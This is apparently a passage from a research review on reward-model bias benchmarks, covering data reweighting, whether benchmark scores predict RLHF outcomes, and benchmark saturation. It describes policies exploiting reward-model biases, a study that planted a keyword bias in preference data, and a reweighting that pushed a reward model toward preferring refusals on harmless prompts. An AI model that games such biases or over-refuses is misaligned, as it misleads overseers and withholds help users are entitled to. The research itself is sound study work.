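Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change the training data instead of the finished model. They first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered copies of its parameters and recorded, for each copy, the loss on the training pairs and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. If the loss on one training pair tends to rise and fall with the loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight in training should improve hard accuracy. The measure of this relationship is the pair's susceptibility:

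$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell - L\big]$$

Here φ is the loss on a group of benchmark comparisons, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and L is the average training loss. The researchers used these values to calculate a weight for every pair, to try to lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

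| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

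Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The researchers intended both changes, so the average across all three difficulty levels is more informative, and it fell by 0.4 points. About nine points of the gain in hard accuracy came from chat, which has a tenth of the prompts but counts for a quarter of the score.

The model's original results show why hard accuracy should be read with the other two figures. Hard accuracy was almost the same in chat (29.9%) and code (29.1%), but the estimated style bonus was about 0.9 in chat and 0.6 in code. The weaker bias in code was enough to produce a similar score because the model could hardly tell right programs from wrong ones, even when their styles matched.

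In chat, the reweighting removed the average bias, since easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal. But both are about nine points below normal accuracy, and in the additive model all three should be equal once the bonus is zero. The retrained model probably still responds to style, favouring the longer response in some pairs and the shorter one in others, and these effects cancel out on average.

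The reweighting's worst side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. In these comparisons, the correct response is a full answer and the flawed one is a shorter or plainer refusal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The longer response was clearly the better one in these pairs, but the reweighting treated them as evidence of bias, cutting their average weight to 0.27 and reversing the labels of more than a quarter of them. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on hard comparisons was still 14.6 points.

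A more detailed target, with separate losses for each domain, largely avoided this. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. However, the gain on hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first target. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the training weights and to measure the result, though they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

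### Putting a new attribute into the matrix

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. They noticed, for example, that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, which the benchmark doesn't test. An automatically found attribute can replace the three styles. For triple spaces, a builder needs only two levels, normal and triple spacing, so each prompt needs four responses. Of the four comparisons, two are normal, one is easy and one is hard.

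With s levels, there are s² comparisons, of which s are normal and the rest divide equally between easy and hard:

| Style levels | Responses to score | Comparisons | Normal | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A reward model scores each response once, so the compute it needs grows only with the number of responses. An LLM judge has to evaluate every comparison, preferably in both orders, which takes 32 judgments per prompt for four levels. The extra comparisons reuse the same responses, so they add less evidence than independent comparisons would. The uncertainty of the result depends mainly on the number of prompts.

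Crossing ten attributes that are each present or absent gives 1,024 styles and more than a million comparisons per prompt. Testing the attributes one at a time takes 40 comparisons per prompt, but misses any effect that appears only when two attributes occur together.

Triple spaces suit this design well because, unlike RM-Bench's summaries, they leave every word in place. The errors should be subtle, as in RM-Bench's chat items, so that the quality gap is small enough for a bonus of about one point to reverse some rankings. The prompts would have to come from topics where the spacing raises the reward. On workplace emails, where it lowers the reward, the comparisons labelled "hard" would be the easier ones.

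An invented quotation suits style-controlled pairs less well. The easy comparison would add the quotation to the correct response, which would then contain a fabrication. Both responses would be faulty in different ways, so the builder could no longer assume that the "correct" one should win.

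## Do scores on these benchmarks predict what happens in training?

The test pairs described so far show which features a reward model scores higher. They don't show whether a policy trained with that reward model will learn the same bias, or whether a reward model with a better benchmark score produces a better policy. These two questions can have different answers, because a policy can become more useful overall while filling its answers with a feature nobody wanted. A reward model can also have a strong bias that no policy ever exploits. Most of the evidence is about overall policy quality.

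### Four reward models and four policies

Liu and colleagues checked whether reward models with higher RM-Bench scores lead to better policies after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained with them. All four policies started from the same 13-billion-parameter model.

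They then compared each reward model's accuracy in mathematics, code and safety with its policy's results on tasks of the same kind. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When they used RewardBench scores instead, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

The two p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably one for each policy in each of the three domains. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so we can't conclude from these data that RM-Bench is the better predictor. The three results for each policy also aren't independent. If there were only four independent points, RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45.

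Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share one style. That is plausible, but choosing a different measure for some domains can make a correlation look stronger than it is. They caution that the correlation may not hold for other starting models, training algorithms or settings.

Another comparison, more relevant to bias, used Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark that can correct its scores for length and markdown. Policies held up better under this correction when their reward models had higher hard accuracy on RM-Bench's chat items. A comparison on AlpacaEval that corrected only for length gave a similar result. We would expect this if policies learn a preference for style from their reward models. But the evidence again comes from four reward models, whose training data differed in many other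 ways.

### A robust reward model against a standard one

Wu and colleagues compared a standard reward model with a regularised one, which they had trained to score paraphrases alike. In the first experiment, a policy wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and they kept the response that each reward model scored highest. In the second, they trained one copy of the policy further on each reward model's top-scoring responses, then sampled one answer per prompt from each copy. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the outputs.

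The regularised reward model led to better outputs in every setting, and these outputs won up to 59% of comparisons. Stricter control for length did not change the overall result. Both reward models were useful, since outputs chosen with them or produced by policies trained with them beat the original policy's outputs 60% to 80% of the time.

The standard model scored higher on the original RewardBench items, but the regularised model led in most categories of the robustness benchmark's transformed items. Only the transformed items predicted the winner correctly, and this comparison covers just one pair of reward models. The judge might also have favoured the regularised model, because the judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases used in that model's training.

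Neither experiment used reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues warn that some edits drastically change a reward model's scores but change few of its rankings, which could make reinforcement learning unstable. Ranking accuracy would not reveal this problem.

### Where benchmark score and outcome part ways

The largest study of this kind accompanies RewardBench 2. To test best-of-n selection, Malik and colleagues had one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual recall and other skills. They then used 113 reward models to choose among the responses. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality section was the best predictor, and its mathematics section was especially informative about mathematics and code.

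Two features of the study make a high correlation more likely. The 113 reward models range from weak to strong, which makes a trend easier to see. Best-of-16 selection also closely resembles the benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four finished responses.

The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same policy with 17 reward models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so a higher score within that range did not predict a better policy.

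Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. The largest drops came when the reward model and the policy had different origins, such as when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was used to train the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu share a base model, but different developers trained them further. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Loosening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point did not remove the gap. Other benchmarks also predicted PPO results poorly.

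Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary for strong RLHF training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading that reward model.

These results provide little evidence about whether policies pick up biases, because most of the tasks check whether an answer is correct. For example, a policy that put triple spaces between its words could still get full marks in mathematics.

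### A keyword that spread from the data to the policy

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, followed one arbitrary feature, the word "AI", through the whole process. They trained a policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either helpful responses that mentioned AI often or poor or harmful responses that didn't mention it.

GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. In 41.2% of the pairs only the chosen response contained the keyword, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

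The bias test used 1,000 new prompts. For each one, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses, one with the keyword and one without. The reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four external reward models showed the opposite tendency, scoring that version higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs.

The researchers then used the biased reward model on the policy that had written the data. Best-of-16 selection raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 20% to 60%, and PPO raised it from 19.4% to 100%. Most of this increase probably wasn't caused by the reward model's bias, because under best-of-n selection the keyword also became more common with all four external reward models, which had scored it lower on the matched pairs.

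The reason is that the policy's responses with the keyword were much better than those without it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the external model in which the triple-space bias was found, scored responses with the keyword 4.5 points lower on average on the matched pairs, but 31 points higher among the policy's own responses. The biased reward model scored responses with the keyword 0.6 points higher on matched pairs and 8.5 points higher among the policy's own responses, so the bias accounts for only about 7% of the latter gap. When Hahm and colleagues trained a policy whose responses were equally good with and without the keyword, best-of-n selection no longer made the keyword more common.

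A reward model can pass a bias test and still make an attribute more common during training, if the policy's better responses happen to contain it. Matched pairs can't detect this because they hold everything except the attribute constant.

Hahm and colleagues also experimented with ordinary policies, in which the keyword was not associated with quality. They trained new reward models on the biased data and used them for PPO on versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. At the point in training when quality was highest, the share of responses with the keyword had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the Llama model. This is better evidence that a policy can pick up a reward model's bias, although the effect is far smaller than the rise to 100%.

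However, if the researchers used 500 prompts, as in their main experiments, the second increase is from 55 responses to 75 and could be due to chance. "AI" also appears in stock phrases such as "as an AI", which might become more common for other reasons. A PPO run with an unbiased reward model would have helped to rule these out.

The strength of a preference on matched pairs also predicted the outcome of training poorly. Hahm and colleagues repeated PPO on the original policy with three types of reward model designed to resist spurious attributes, all trained on data from the same source. InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to preferences, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds artificial pairs to the training data.

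| Reward model | Pairs in which the keyword version scored higher | Highest keyword rate during PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

InfoRM preferred the keyword more often than the standard model did, but the policy trained with it used the keyword less. That policy also improved less in quality, so it may have learned less from its reward model. The policy trained with WARM put the keyword in every response, yet GPT-4.1 judged it better than its original version more than 90% of the time, so the improvement in quality alone would not have revealed the bias. In similar pairs, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time.

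Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between keyword and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. Their results suggest that a small amount of biased data can be enough. When 5% of otherwise ordinary preference pairs had the keyword only in the chosen response, best-of-n selection increased use of the keyword about as much as with the original biased data.

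### Biases that a policy may never reach

Some biases may have no effect on training because the policy never writes text that triggers them. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to their own findings, noting that the text that would exploit some of the biases may be very different from what a policy normally writes. Triple spaces are an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues argue that these biases are still worth knowing about because it is hard to predict whether or when the behaviour will appear during training.

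For best-of-n selection, the objection can be made precise. If a share p of the policy's responses has the attribute, then even a reward model that always picks such a response can't raise the share above

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this limit to three attributes, using how often each one appeared in the unedited responses that Wang and colleagues sampled.

| Attribute | Share before selection | Limit with best-of-16 |
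|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's vigilance | 33.1% | 99.8% |
| Unsourced quotation | 1.6% | 23% |
| Triple spaces | None found | 0% if the policy never writes them |

So selection can put the praise in almost every response, while the quotation would still appear in only a minority. But finding no triple spaces in about 250 responses doesn't prove the policy never writes them. The true share could be as high as 1.2%, which would put the limit at about 18%.

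Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can make a rewarded attribute more common in the next batch of responses. PPO usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If an attribute earns a constant bonus b and is otherwise unrelated to the reward, the ideal solution changes its odds as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\,b/\beta}$$

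Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, the 1.27-point bonus for triple spaces would multiply the odds of a response containing them by about 100 billion. In theory, even an extremely rare attribute could end up in most responses.

The policy has to produce a response with the attribute before the reward model can reward the attribute. If one response in a million has triple spaces and training samples 100,000 responses, the chance that any of them has triple spaces is only about 10%. Two training runs with the same reward model could therefore end differently, which supports Wang and colleagues' reply.

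A policy might also reach a rare attribute gradually. In the search, extra spacing in general raised the reward. If a few accidental double spaces also raise it, training could make them more common and eventually lead to triple spaces. This is speculative, since nobody has shown a policy doing it.

The preference for plausible false details is easier to exploit because language models already invent details. Wang and colleagues suggest that this preference may be one reason RLHF can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

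### Counting the attribute before and after training

Counting how often a policy's responses have the attribute before and after training shows directly whether the policy picked up the bias. Both counts should use the same new prompts, drawn from the topic where the bias appeared. Triple spaces are rare, so it helps that a short script can count them in many thousands of responses.

Researchers should repeat the count with a second policy that has the same starting point, prompts and settings but learns from a reward model without the bias. If the attribute becomes more common only with the biased reward model, the policy has probably learned the bias. If it becomes equally common with both, something else caused the increase, such as a link between the attribute and quality like the one Hahm and colleagues built. If it never appears, the bias had no visible effect in that run, but a policy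 trained for longer or from a different starting point could still exploit the bias.

The *BiasReducer* experiment with Qwen3-4B came close to this design for length, since the policy trained with the edited reward model wrote shorter responses than the one trained with the original. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is still unknown whether triple spaces or invented quotations would spread to one in the same way.

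## How quickly do these test sets go stale, and what can renew them?

A test set helps developers choose between reward models only while better models score higher on it for the right reasons, and this can stop being true within months. The best score on RewardBench passed 90% about three months after launch, and the best score on RM-Bench did so after nine months.

### Four ways a test set loses value

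Saturation is the easiest problem to see. Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, the small differences between them mean little.

A set also loses value when its items, or close copies of them, enter training data. A reward model may then rank a pair correctly because it has already learned the answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025; not the RM-Bench team) made an unusually thorough attempt to prevent this. They trained their reward models on 26 million preference pairs from public sources, after removing any pair that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with a benchmark prompt. A later check for runs as short as five, in responses as well as prompts, found no further contamination. But a paraphrased item can pass such a check, and the check covers only the preference data, not the pretraining text of the underlying Llama or Qwen model.

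Developers can also train against the types of bias in a set without using its items. This training may succeed in removing the bias, or it may teach the model to penalise the attribute everywhere, as apparently happened with the debiased reward model of Zhou and colleagues. Conflict pairs can't distinguish between these outcomes.

Finally, a set may target the weaknesses of a model that people no longer use. For example, Fein and colleagues found that a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, favoured long answers, while several newer reward models marked them down. Conflict pairs in which the worse answer is the long one would expose the older model's bias, but the newer models would score well on them because of their opposite bias.

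The remedy depends on why the test set went stale. New prompts fix leakage, for example, but a model that penalises every long answer will score just as well on them as on the old ones.

### The best scores since 2024

The table shows the best scores reported at each date. Blank cells mean that the source gave no result.

| Date of results | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Source of scores |
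|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of each benchmark | 80.8% | 70.1% | 46.6% | 79.3% | 79.6% | Several |
| July 2025 | 97.8% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 86.2% | | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| February 2026 | | | | 88.1% | 79.6% | Lai and colleagues |
| June 2026 | | 91.5% | | 85.2% | | *Skill-RM* |
| October 2026 | 97.6% | 92.3% | | 76.4% | | *CLM-as-a-Judge* |

RewardBench came out in March 2024, RM-Bench and JudgeBench in October 2024, and JudgeBench-Pro in February 2026. In the first row, the RewardBench score is for Starling-RM-34B, one of the models in the launch paper, and the JudgeBench score is for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a month before that benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues published both scores in 2025. The hard accuracy of 46.6% is for the model that led RM-Bench overall at launch, although a few models with lower overall scores had higher hard accuracy.

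The figure of three months for RewardBench comes from ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model from June 2024 that scores 90.4% on it. An experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B passed 90% on RM-Bench in July 2025, both overall and on the hard comparisons. In these results, no model has reached 90% on JudgeBench after 24 months or on JudgeBench-Pro after eight, though no new JudgeBench-Pro scores seem to have appeared since its launch. The sources include no tests of the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 as judges, and those models might well pass 90% on both.

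The scores from July 2025 and June 2026 are mostly self-reported. *Skill-RM* (2026) presents a judging system built on Qwen3.5, and its best scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench come from different versions. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 91.5% on RM-Bench, while a larger one scored 84.2% there but scored higher on JudgeBench.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) independently tests a Skywork model on 70% of the items in each benchmark and reports an RM-Bench score of 92.3%. It calls the model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, but three versions have that size, with self-reported RM-Bench scores from 82.6% to 96.0%. The result therefore confirms that at least one version scores above 90%, but not that the best one reaches 96%.

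Scores on JudgeBench also depend on how researchers average them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 86.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting and 83.4% for their own best Skywork model. Both figures weight four subjects equally. The published percentages fit 154 knowledge pairs, 98 reasoning pairs, 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, a total that matches the 350 pairs GPT-4o wrote. Weighting every pair equally instead puts the Skywork model ahead, with 286 correct against 283 for o3-mini. The other 270 pairs in JudgeBench don't seem to be part of these results, whereas Lai and colleagues used all 620.

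One subject in a benchmark can become too easy before the benchmark as a whole does. The same version of o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, so the coding pairs can no longer distinguish it from a better judge.

These dates don't show how quickly test sets age. The jump on RM-Bench came from a single developer's models, and the next system in the table to pass 90% was Skill-RM, 20 months after launch. There is even less evidence for sets built specifically to measure bias, such as JudgeBiasBench and TraceJudgeBench, because the published scores come from their launch papers. Nobody has measured how quickly such a set ages, or how much of any rise in scores comes from leaked items rather than better judgment.

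Researchers also keep using older benchmarks after models score highly on them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation but uses it because it remains popular. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) claims to surpass all open-source reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, with 76.1% on RM-Bench. Its comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose standard Llama version had a reported RM-Bench score of 92.8% in 2025. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also omits that model and reports 75.7% on RM-Bench. A test set can therefore look unsaturated in one paper a year after another paper reported a score above 90% on it.

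### When is a benchmark saturated?

A score of 90% is a convenient marker, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark can still separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of that ability near the highest score that models can reach. They measure it by comparing the best score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅ on a benchmark with n items:

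$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

SE estimates how much the difference between the two scores could vary by chance. The index S is close to 1 when the five leading scores lie closer together than SE, and close to 0 when they are far apart. With α = 1, SE is the usual standard error for two independent scores. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 so that very large benchmarks don't automatically count as unsaturated. They call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation.

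The next table applies the formula to the scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Best score | Fifth-best score | Items | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8% | 94.4% | 2,985 | 0.43 | below 0.001 |
| RM-Bench | 96.0% | 82.6% | 1,327 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| JudgeBench | 86.2% | 79.3% | 350 | 0.73 | 0.003 |

With α = 0.5, JudgeBench is the most saturated of the three, even though its scores are the lowest, because it has few items and its top models have similar scores. RM-Bench is the least saturated because only two closely related models scored above 84%. With α = 1, none of the three counts as saturated. The choice of α also matters in the original study, where only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when α changed from 0.5 to 1, although their order remained similar.

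The index also can't show whether the remaining differences are worth measuring. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently come with better results on other benchmarks. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4% on RewardBench and Starling-RM-34B scores 80.8%, but they average about 60% and 61%, respectively, on the six other benchmarks in the comparison.

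Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, report that 29 benchmarks in that study showed high or very high saturation, including 54.5% of the benchmarks over 60 months old and 42.9% of those under 24 months. With only 60 benchmarks, that gap could easily be due to chance. The figures also compare different benchmarks at one time rather than following each one as it ages.

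It is uncertain how well these results apply to reward models, because Akhtar and colleagues' description of their selection lists knowledge, reasoning, several languages, coding, long texts, factuality and agent tasks, but not benchmarks for reward models or judges. Still, more than 40% of the benchmarks in the youngest group had already saturated, which shows that a new benchmark can saturate quickly.

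### High scores with the biases still in place

A reward model can improve on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by becoming less biased or by becoming better at spotting flaws. The additive model from earlier sections can roughly separate the two by estimating a quality gap g and a style bonus b from the easy and hard accuracies.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Quality gap g | Style bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
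| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 86.5% | 1.49 | 0.39 |

The bonus fell by about 40%, but the quality gap grew much more. Hard accuracy would be about 80% with the new gap and the old bonus, but only 57% with the old gap and the new bonus. So most of the improvement probably came from better judgment of quality, and the score could have risen almost as far with the bias unchanged. The estimate is rough because both accuracies are averages over four domains.

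The remaining bonus can still decide close comparisons, such as those in best-of-n selection.

Fein and colleagues looked for such biases directly in five reward models: the DeBERTa model, one from the research institute Allen AI, and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2.

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model unaffected by length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. For all five models, the two rates differed significantly. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the normal correct answers but often ranked the padded ones above the wrong answers. Several newer models did worse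 when the correct answer was padded.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B seems to penalise length in some cases and favour it in others. Fein and colleagues cite it as a model that penalises verbosity too much, but on RM-Bench it does better when the correct response has the richer style. These results are compatible because the longer versions in RM-Bench contain extra explanation and formatting, while the mathematics answers contain mostly padding. "Length bias" is therefore too broad a label for deciding whether an old set still covers a model's weakness.

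To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer had this phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models still preferred the one without the phrase. A small penalty for hesitation might be reasonable if the answer is correct, but it is harder to defend when both answers are wrong.

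In the sycophancy test, the user's message suggested an answer. The researchers kept only questions whose answers the reward model ranked correctly without the suggestion. The next table combines their results for the three Skywork models with the benchmark scores from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
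|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.2% | 54.8% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 93.7% | 70.1% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 96.4% | 86.5% | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The Llama model has the best benchmark scores, but it agreed with wrong suggestions more often than the larger Qwen model did. The Allen AI model agreed with 58.3% of wrong suggestions and the DeBERTa model with 63.3%.

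Some of this may be a reaction to any extra sentence in the prompt rather than sycophancy. Even when the suggestion was right, the Llama model failed to choose it 10.7% of the time, on questions it had ranked correctly before. The DeBERTa model agreed with right suggestions (60.2%) slightly less often than with wrong ones, so its results may be mostly noise. A neutral sentence would be a useful control, as with the race pairs in JudgeBiasBench.

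Fein and colleagues also found that answer order affects the results when the prompt lists possible answers. Moving the correct answer among positions A to D changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

The evidence for a bias toward the style of particular language models is weaker. For 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how probable the text was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1 in either direction, though for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. These are ordinary responses rather than matched pairs, so text typical of a certain language model might score higher because it is better.

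They then tried to remove the simpler biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to an attribute and subtracting it. Correcting for length reduced the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and correcting for expressions of uncertainty left it at 70.1%. The method therefore preserved nearly all of the models' accuracy, but because the scores barely changed, a high score on RewardBench 2 gives little information about these biases.

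### A set selected against one model

Selecting pairs that one model gets wrong makes a test set harder, but it is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each rank 300 of 1,000 pairs wrongly and share 180 of those mistakes. If only the first model's 300 mistakes are kept, its accuracy is 0% and the second model's is 40%, although both scored 70% on the full set. Selecting the second model's mistakes instead would reverse the result.

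JudgeBench-Pro has this problem with Qwen3-32B, which its builders used to filter the drafts. If Qwen3-32B gives the same verdicts again, it will score 0%, while GPT-4o scores 25.3%. The two are close on the original JudgeBench. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports 61.5% for Qwen3-32B, and Lai and colleagues report 63.3% for GPT-4o, though the protocols differ. The gap on JudgeBench-Pro would therefore exaggerate any real difference between them.

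The unfairness continues after people stop using the selecting model. A later model with similar training may share many of its mistakes and score lower than an equally good model from another company.

A builder who needs hard pairs can use several unrelated models to select them, but should test each model only on pairs that the others selected. That way, a model's own scores don't affect which pairs it is tested on. The test sets will differ slightly between models, so they need enough pairs in common for a fair comparison.

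### New prompts and new searches

The best-known example of a renewable benchmark is Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021. It began with four tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. People write examples that a current language model gets wrong but that another person can answer correctly. Developers can train a better model on these examples, and the next round targets the new model. For reward models, an automated search could do much of this human work, but people would still need to check the pairs.

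The cheapest way to renew a test set is to keep the known biases and change the prompts. This replaces items that may have leaked and shows whether good results depended on the old ones. Language models can write the new pairs cheaply, so most of the expense is checking them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues paid $0.10 to $0.70 for each human annotation, which took ten seconds to five minutes. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At those rates, reviewing 1,000 new pairs twice each would cost $200 to $1,400 and take about a week. Subtle pairs could well take longer, since reviewers must judge quality and also compare the edit with the original.

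Leaving the checks to language models would save money but lower the quality of the labels. In the same study, language models working alone agreed with the verified human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled pairs as examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. People working without language model tools reached 81% and 76%.

If newer reward models no longer have the old biases, new prompts won't help, and a builder needs to run a new search on the current models. The search by Wang and colleagues suits open reward models, where scoring many edited responses is cheap. Lai and colleagues found a full search too expensive for judges available only through a paid service. They searched small open models instead, which can reveal a larger model's biases only if the small models share them.

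The number of biases a search finds also depends on its settings. BiasScope accepted 27 biases for Qwen2.5-7B when it tested candidates after every round, but only 21 when it tested them at the end. A new version of a benchmark may therefore contain fewer biases than the old one even if the models have not improved. Builders should keep the search settings the same across versions and search several target models, so that no single model's weaknesses dominate the set.

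### Withheld biases and private items

To test whether debiasing works beyond the listed biases, a builder can withhold a whole family of related biases from training. Adding new items doesn't test this. For example, developers might receive training pairs about length, lists and bold type, while the test uses invented quotations, false details and fake citations. A model that has only learned to penalise lists would not do any better on the test. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they trained a reward model on paraphrases and tested it on other edits.

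The families must be broad. Withholding "elaboration" while training against "length" would be a weak test, because a model could pass it by penalising long answers. The drawback of withholding a family is that developers can't repair its biases directly, and once the builder publishes the pairs, that family can no longer serve as an unseen test. Builders therefore need to keep searching for new families.

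Keeping items private makes leaks less likely, but then outsiders can't check the labels, and the host has to run every model. This is easy for open reward models, but testing a commercial judge sends the items to the company that sells it. Private data can also make results harder to compare, as happened with reWordBench.

It is also unclear how much keeping a test set private slows saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that it had little effect, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Privacy also does not prevent ordinary saturation, in which models become good at the task.

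### A fixed core for comparing versions

If a benchmark replaces all its pairs at once, nobody can tell whether a lower score means a worse model or harder pairs. The builder can solve this by keeping a fixed core of pairs in every version and adding fresh ones made by the same procedure. Researchers can then compare reward models from different years on the core, and run a few older models on the fresh pairs to see whether those are harder.

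The core will age too, but the fresh pairs can reveal it. If its items leak into training data, newer models should gain more on the core than on the fresh pairs:

$$\text{excess}=(\text{core}_{\text{new}}-\text{fresh}_{\text{new}})-(\text{core}_{\text{old}}-\text{fresh}_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an old model scores 70% on the core and 68% on the fresh pairs, and a new one scores 90% and 80%. The gap is 2 points for the old model and 10 for the new one, so the excess is 8 points. This suggests that part of the new model's gain on the core comes from familiarity with the core's items. The old model has to predate the core, because otherwise familiarity may have raised its core score too.

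Detecting a small leak takes many pairs. With 500 core pairs, 500 fresh pairs and accuracies near 80%, the uncertainty is about ±7 points, so an excess of 8 points would be barely significant. With 2,000 of each, the uncertainty falls to about ±3.5 points. The comparison is also less reliable when accuracy is near 100%, because a model then has little room to gain on the core pairs.

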